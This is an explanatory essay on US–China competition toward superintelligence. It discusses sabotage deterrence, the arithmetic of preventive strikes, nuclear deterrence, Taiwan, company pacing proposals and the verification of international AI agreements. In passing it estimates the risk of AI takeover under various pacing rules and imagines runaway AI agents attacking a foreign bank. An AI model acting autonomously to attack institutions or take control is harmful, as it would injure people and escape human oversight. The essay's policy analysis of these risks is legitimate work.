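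The obvious defence is to make data centres harder to attack. Mazarr favours this, along with a formal American promise not to attack China's AI programme. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the country's AI more resilient. Supporters of MAIM disagree, because a rival could see heavy fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, since it would stop the rival from spying on the project. Weaker security would leave the model open to theft, so a state that relied on MAIM would give up some of the control that a safe win requires.

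Hendrycks and Khoja answer much of this criticism fairly by pointing out that poor intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and early attacks would be dangers in any race to superintelligence, even if no one had proposed MAIM. Their critics have shown that mutual sabotage would be an unreliable way to keep the peace, but not that a rival would refrain from sabotage.

### The case for a preventive attack

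In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational governments fight wars, even when a bargain would leave both sides better off, mainly because they hide their strength and resolve and because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that this lack of trust in particular could lead to war before one state develops superintelligence. The promise of noninterference that Aschenbrenner proposed has this problem because China could not enforce it.

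Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might make the promise believable. A president could stake the country's reputation on it, but a government that expected to dominate the world might accept a ruined reputation. Leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds once domination becomes possible. The United States could also train its AI to respect other countries' sovereignty, but China would have to believe that nobody would retrain it. Patell and Guest conclude that full reassurance is very hard if China is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. If China is unsure, partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

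A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance, in Beijing's estimate, that an American superintelligence would end in Chinese subjugation, and *q* the chance that an attack would prevent this. Let *r* be the risk that the attack leads to nuclear war, and *N* how bad that would be compared with subjugation. Leaving other costs aside, attacking makes sense if:

*p* × *q* > *r* × *N*

Suppose the rival thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of being subjugated if it does nothing (*p* = 0.7), and that nuclear war would be five times as bad as subjugation. Count subjugation as one unit of harm. A missile strike with a 50 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war would be a terrible choice, because it would prevent 0.35 units of expected harm but add 1. A cyberattack with a 20 per cent chance of working and a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war would be worth trying, because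 it would prevent 0.14 units and add only 0.05. But if reassurance lowered *p* to 0.2, the cyberattack would prevent only 0.04 units and would not be worth trying. Judging by these invented numbers, sabotage seems much more likely than open war, and preventing it would not seem to require perfect trust.

There are good reasons to doubt that China would start a war. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, though they add that visible signs of an intelligence explosion could change this. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Even a cyberattack carries some risk, since the 2018 US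 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework for judging when a state might attack. A RAND study based on this work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This finding implies that the United States might itself attack after winning the race. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that Washington might also threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if Beijing were about to reach superintelligence first.

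Delaney has put numbers on the whole sequence. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States does not back down. That would not necessarily mean war, because American developers might keep working in better-protected buildings. These are one analyst's guesses, but anyone who shares them should count peace among the less secure conditions for a safe win.

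### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

China has less reason to attack if its nuclear weapons can still protect it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani describes a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, as the cornerstone of deterrence. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with America's but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons.

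Superintelligence could cancel such a deterrent only by enabling either a perfect first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all would be only 37 per cent, and the defender could use decoys to lower that chance further.

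A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a country can deliver a bomb without a missile. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence. A state can guard against hacking by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and sending orders using printed tables of random codes, which even a superintelligence could not predict without information about them.

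Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. A weaker state can therefore hold out if it cares more about the dispute. On this view, an American superintelligence could make the United States far richer and better armed without enabling the country to dictate terms to China on anything China considered vital.

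Fearon's argument is strong against the specific schemes Aschenbrenner describes, but it cannot rule out methods nobody has thought of. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, and he doubts the value of planning for powers nobody can define. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. According to an interview summary by Rodriguez, very fast AI progress could also open "windows of vulnerability" before states have time to adapt. China might know how to restore its deterrent and still be too late, because a submarine takes years to build.

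China's leaders would also have to believe Fearon's argument. Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were impossible. The United States could reduce that fear by not trying to undermine China's nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner's hope of overcoming nuclear deterrence increases the fear, even if it is mistaken.

### Taiwan's chips

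Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The United States depends on chips made in Taiwan to stay ahead in AI, while American export controls prevent China from legally buying most of the best ones. A war that stopped production in Taiwan would therefore hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, although it would do enormous damage to both economies. The effect on AI would be slow, because American companies would keep the chips they already had. Losing the factories would matter little if superintelligence were months away, but a great deal if it were five years away.

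A war that began for other reasons could also extend to attacks on AI infrastructure. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Fearon adds that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an invasion, so AI might make Taiwan easier to attack as well as more valuable.

### What China says and does

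China's official AI plans are ambitious but mostly do not concern superintelligence. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on adoption, with targets of more than 70 per cent for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking say that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. These experts also see free, open models as a way to win users abroad.

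Delaney suggests that China may trust its ability to follow quickly, and that influential people there are more likely than Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with either attitude can tolerate being some months behind, so a preventive attack is less likely. But if China is wrong and discovers its mistake late, it could be unprepared and have less time to choose a careful response.

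Some Chinese companies do aim for superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said that his company is pursuing AGI. Like similar statements by American executives, these may be meant partly for investors and recruits. They show that the ambition exists in China, but not that the state has a programme to pursue it.

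The American and Chinese governments may each fail to distinguish the other country's private companies from its state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing system AlphaGo, which a Google company built in Britain, as a sign of American state power. If Beijing sees American laboratories as part of the state, leaving development to private companies will do little to reassure it. Washington could likewise mistake Alibaba for part of the Chinese state.

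Beijing is also paying attention to safety, and its guidelines of October 2026 cover monitoring and emergency response. But a state can prepare for accidents and still race, so these guidelines are weak evidence about its aims. Chinese officials could also reasonably suspect that American calls for pacing are another way to keep China behind. Amodei wants both countries to slow down but wants America to keep its lead, and his company lobbies for tighter chip controls.

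China's public conduct fits the view of Rendall and colleagues that it is not yet racing to superintelligence, but a secret programme would not show up in public plans, and China could change course quickly. Suppose that five equally large Chinese laboratories pooled their chips. The merged laboratory would have five times the computing power of each, and the Institute for Progress estimates that every doubling is worth 3.25 months:

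3.25 × log₂(5) ≈ 7.5 months

In theory, the merger would erase the average American lead if it went smoothly and American companies stayed separate, but it probably would not go smoothly. A sudden concentration of chips or researchers in one state-run project would therefore be better evidence of a race than any speech. As Forethought warned, an American national project might provoke a race.

### Who benefits from the story of a race

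American companies have done much to spread the idea that China is racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues that traces how the industry used the idea. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Wang warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on military AI, and Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. The data-analysis company Palantir made similar arguments and won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

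The story of a race with China has been used to justify opposite policies: export controls under President Biden and deregulation under President Trump. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done if they "attach the word China" to it.

None of this proves that the story is false. A contractor can profit from a real threat, and some of the people who warn about China would lose money under the policies they support. Not everyone who uses the language wants a contest for dominance. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a bid for a monopoly would invite sabotage. Transformer has interests of its own, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also backed some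 of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy.

The study gives Washington a reason to check companies' claims about China against intelligence from sources with no commercial interest. Beijing's misreadings are harder to correct, because its analysts can read the same advertisements and testimony but cannot easily tell a company's sales pitch from American national strategy.

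## Coordination among developers and states as the alternative

American AI companies helped spread the story of a race with China, but in 2026 many of their leaders began to argue for slowing down. A coordinated slowdown can fail if companies within one country undercut one another on safety, or if states break their agreements. A government can stop the undercutting with a law that binds every company within its borders. No authority can bind states in the same way, so a state will keep an agreement only while it can see that the others are keeping it and still prefers the result to a race.

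### The companies' call for pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic gave few details but said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down.

At the end of July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, or limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown but did not ask anyone to start one. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by then,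 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff, so the letter is better evidence of what some senior researchers fear than of what most employees think. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that security measures and oversight would do little to restrain a system that was rapidly improving itself.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out three steps:

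1. Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives outside experts the same kind of access as its employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

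The second step needs a government, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither of them endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

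Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot choose how much their supervisors see. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI sped up its research, and the company then redacted the most important evidence from their report because competitors could have used it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is now giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but that companies still decide what outsiders see. thezvi thinks the laboratories have already fallen short of their promise, partly because full access would expose their intellectual property. The rest of Amodei's plan depends on these evaluators, since no company will slow down for long if it cannot check that its competitors have too.

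### What one company can achieve alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asks Congress to require a longer wait before such use, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, from every leading company. He also wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model.

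Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain. The figures are medians of wide ranges.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
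| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same two points |

Postponing the run therefore gains only about one day for every two or three weeks of delay, because Anthropic continued its other research and its staff and AI systems could keep finding better methods. A waiting period gains more because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect of postponing the run, but even an effect several times larger would gain only a week or two.

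A company that stopped all its research would run into a different limit, because its competitors would catch up:

Delay to the frontier = the shorter of the pause and the company's lead over its nearest rival

If a company two months ahead of its rivals stopped for six months, it would hold back the frontier by only two. For the other four it would fall behind and have less influence over how the industry treated safety. Amodei hopes to avoid this through a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers until its rivals copy them. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is an example. But companies would find it harder to copy a practice that required giving up a lead than one that required little sacrifice.

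Competition has not always stopped companies from slowing down on their own. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and should use the extra time for preventive controls.

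Anthropic's latest delay does not meet that standard. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the training run's original date or can check when it begins. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to slow down as well would want better evidence.

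### A slowdown led by the government

If the government made every American company slow down together, none would lose its place to another. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the group sets out four ways to do this:

- Temporary pause: companies stop improving their best models. The government could enforce this by requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers.
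- Shares of computing power: companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- Older models for research: companies may use an AI model in AI research only if they finished training it some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Limit on risk: independent assessors estimate how much risk each company is creating, and the government orders any company above the limit to reduce it.

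The group would start with the pause, then replace it with one of the two middle options, and work towards a limit on risk. Auditors inside the companies would enforce the rules. Safety research is often hard to tell apart from ordinary AI research, but the auditors would not have to decide which was which, because companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the 25 per cent. A company that secretly used the 25 per cent to improve its models would pay for the work and have to share the results with its competitors.

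A limit on risk is the most attractive option in principle, because a company could move faster by becoming safer. The AI Futures Project illustrates it with a limit of about 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. It assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything. Over that period the limit would allow a total risk of AI takeover of:

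1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42

That is close to the group's target of about 40 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. But a slowdown would lengthen the period. Over 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60 per cent, so a regulator would have to tighten the limit as the slowdown went on. Nobody can yet measure these risks to the nearest 10 percentage points, let alone to within 1 per cent a month. By December the group had concluded that a monthly risk limit was not the right way to pace development for now, and it preferred limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

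Risk estimates would also be easy to abuse. A government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, a realistic worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A fixed share of computing power would apply to every company equally, and an auditor could show that a company had broken the rule without judging its intentions. The rule also avoids the need to measure how capable the best models are, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues is impossible in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*.

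A slowdown in one country gives its developers limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted completely. The group thinks a year could reduce the risk substantially if developers used it well. It also suggests that a slowdown might eventually lengthen the American lead if companies secured their models before building much more powerful ones, because China could otherwise steal those models almost at once.

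Some of the preparation makes sense even for people who doubt that a slowdown is necessary. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could delay cures for diseases and other large benefits, but recommend inexpensive steps now in case automated research proves as dangerous as the companies fear. The White House accord of September 2026 could be a start, though none of the companies' commitments limits the speed of development. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law.

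### Three kinds of agreement between states

Only an agreement between states could gain much more than a year of extra time. A moratorium would halt the development of superintelligence everywhere until researchers knew how to build it safely. The United States and China could instead continue developing AI but limit self-improvement, for example by capping the computing power that each uses for AI research. Or several countries could build AGI in one joint project, as the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought has proposed. Inspectors would have to verify different things under each arrangement.

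| Agreement | What inspectors must verify | Means | What is not yet possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Nobody is training a system above the limit | Registers of chips, inspections of data centres, devices that monitor traffic between chips | Finding every unregistered chip, or detecting research that needs few chips |
| US–China limit on self-improvement | How much computing power goes to AI research, and which models assist it | Auditors inside companies, monitoring devices, published research | Telling research from other uses when a state is trying to hide it |
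| International AGI project | No member has a rival project, and no member can take over the joint one | Staff from every member on site, shared control of the model's weights | Reliable tests for secret loyalties, or a way to stop the host country from seizing the site |

A moratorium has the simplest rule, because inspectors would not have to ask why someone was training a large model. But its limit on computing power would have to keep falling. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given system every year, a limit that was low enough today would be eight times too high in three years. The moratorium would therefore also have to restrict research on algorithms, some of which requires only a few people and a few chips. Its supporters concede that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, but they think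 a race would be worse.

A limit on self-improvement allows more useful work, so governments might accept it more readily, but such a limit is harder to verify because the same chips can both serve customers and run experiments. The AI Futures Project describes software that could help, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a fact about its computing without revealing its data or code. A company would probably have to tamper with its own hardware to defeat such tools. A state could do that, so an international agreement would need tougher devices, such as taps on the network cables between chips. Engineers would still have to develop and install these devices.

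They could also alter data centres so that the chips could run finished models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project thinks that without such preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped. A government that waited for an emergency to fund this research would have only the most expensive way of stopping.

The group's own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, relies heavily on openness. It includes a temporary pause by the United States and China, after which both would publish all their AI research. That would make cheating easier to notice and reduce the reward for discoveries. Semafor's *View* describes the politics of the plan as a bit like a fairy tale, because the plan needs world leaders to set aside their interests.

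MacAskill's model for a joint project is Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its partners ran communications satellites. Members could limit the project's monopoly to the most dangerous systems, such as those that automate AI research, and leave companies to build the rest. They could also divide the keys that decrypt the weights, so that no single country could run the system alone. Foreign staff inside the project would see far more than visiting inspectors. But if the data centres were in Texas, an American president could send in troops, and the other members could not stop him. A project of democracies alone would also leave China still racing, unless China accepted one of the other agreements.

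### What Trump and Xi have agreed

President Trump has ruled out slowing AI development and put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reports that on 24 September, before talks at the White House with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. A few days later, at the signing of the accord, he said that there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place. If he believes that, he has little reason to bargain away a lead.

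The Chinese government also objected to Amodei's proposal, which a spokesperson called unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition. The state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto.

The two governments have still made modest agreements. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December. In Washington they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve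 humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If runaway American agents attacked a Chinese bank, Washington could tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered the attack. The military commitment would be hard to verify, because a weapon that requires human approval may need only a software change to fire without it. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI.

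Xi called in Shenzhen for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the same gathering of leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi committed to nothing specific, and China, as the trailing country, would gain more from talks that slowed the leader down, so these statements do not show that China is ready for a moratorium and America is the only obstacle. But Washington could easily test Xi's sincerity by proposing something concrete, such as a joint trial of monitoring devices in one data centre in each country.

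### How an agreement could fail

The most obvious danger is a secret project. By the earlier estimate, China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100 chips. If inspectors accounted for 95 per cent of it, the missing 5 per cent would equal 140,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. Inspectors could not find the missing chips from American sales records alone, since smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's computing power.

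Finding the missing chips might be easier than counting them. Together they would need roughly 200 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide at one site but easier to hide across twenty. The project would also need experienced researchers, any of whom might talk. A single large training run would not produce superintelligence, so the cheats would have to stay hidden through many experiments. Inspectors could therefore miss many chips and still catch a project in time, unless a sudden discovery let a small project succeed quickly.

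Computing power that accumulates during a pause is a danger even if nobody cheats. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a three-year moratorium, a state that then broke away could do in one month what would have taken eight months at the start, so the agreement would have delayed the race but made it faster. Companies could also use the pause to prepare training data for the day it ended. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" so that neither side could benefit from its stockpile if the deal collapsed. Limiting chip production would be less drastic but would also slow the ordinary use of AI.

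This matters more the longer an agreement has to last. Plan A would postpone superintelligence until 2040. If a deal made in 2026 had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 49 per cent chance of lasting 14 years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would be 23 per cent. A deal that collapsed after ten years would still have been useful if researchers had used the time to solve alignment. Otherwise, the world would face the same danger with many more chips.

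A slowdown could also hand the lead to a reckless company or government, because the developers who obey an agreement are likely to be the ones who worry most about safety. Within one country, a law with real penalties solves most of this problem. An international agreement has to cover every state that could catch up before the others noticed, and that group will grow as chips and methods spread.

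Even a successful agreement would delay whatever good superintelligence might do. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths, or about 0.25 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Amodei and Lifland both expect the first year or two of delay to cut the risk by far more than that. But the benefit of waiting would shrink as the risk fell, and eventually another year of delay would do more harm than good.

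The officials who ran a moratorium might not recognise that point, because proving that superintelligence is safe is as hard for them as for a country that pauses during a race. They also might not want to recognise it, since nobody would blame them if the delay kept a cure from being found. The moratorium could therefore become a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. Negotiators could require governments to renew it every few years, but each renewal would give a government that wanted to race an easy way out. The loss from a permanent ban would be smaller if people could keep using existing AI, which, according to *Semafor*, is already capable enough to support years of growth.

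### Leading and coordinating at once

A legitimate state's lead would reduce some of these dangers. It helps most against a less cautious rival, because the leader can speed up again if it sees the rival catching up. It also gives inspectors more time to detect cheating. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop while the United States is seven months ahead, and China secretly continues at half speed. China would need 14 months to catch up, but if the two had started equal, it would be ahead from the first month.

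For China, the same lead makes American cheating more dangerous. If the United States secretly continued at half speed for those 14 months, its lead would grow from seven months to 14. China would therefore need stricter inspection of American laboratories than the United States needs of Chinese ones, or some compensation for accepting second place. American negotiators would be unlikely to persuade China that their country's lead is a safeguard for everyone, because it is a safeguard against China.

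A lead does nothing to prevent a ban from becoming permanent. It has a mixed effect on the problem of stored-up computing power, because the country with the most chips would be best placed to win a renewed race but would also have the most to gain from starting one.

A country can both lead and coordinate for a while. Lifland would pause American AI research before negotiating, in the hope of showing China that the United States was serious. Only a country that is ahead can risk pausing first. Amodei considers pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might develop the technology first. Slowing down, as he proposes, would use up less of the lead than a pause but would also give Beijing weaker evidence of American restraint.

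Some ways of keeping a lead interfere with an agreement more than others. Protecting model weights from theft interferes very little, and it helps keep dangerous systems away from third parties that haven't signed. Export controls are harder to reconcile with a deal because they target the country whose cooperation it needs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its limits on rented chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The meeting went ahead, so such controls don't rule out modest agreements, but they may well prevent a freeze that would make China's disadvantage permanent. Washington could offer to trade part of its lead for inspections, relaxing the controls in stages as China opened its data centres to inspectors.

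Any serious limit would also require inspections of American companies by people China trusts. The evaluators now at Anthropic come from an American nonprofit that depends on the company's cooperation, and Beijing has no reason to trust their findings. The AI Futures Project expects choosing auditors to be much harder for the two governments together than for Washington alone. To lead and coordinate at the same time, the United States will have to let outsiders inspect the laboratories whose secrets it most wants to protect and confirm that it has slowed down.
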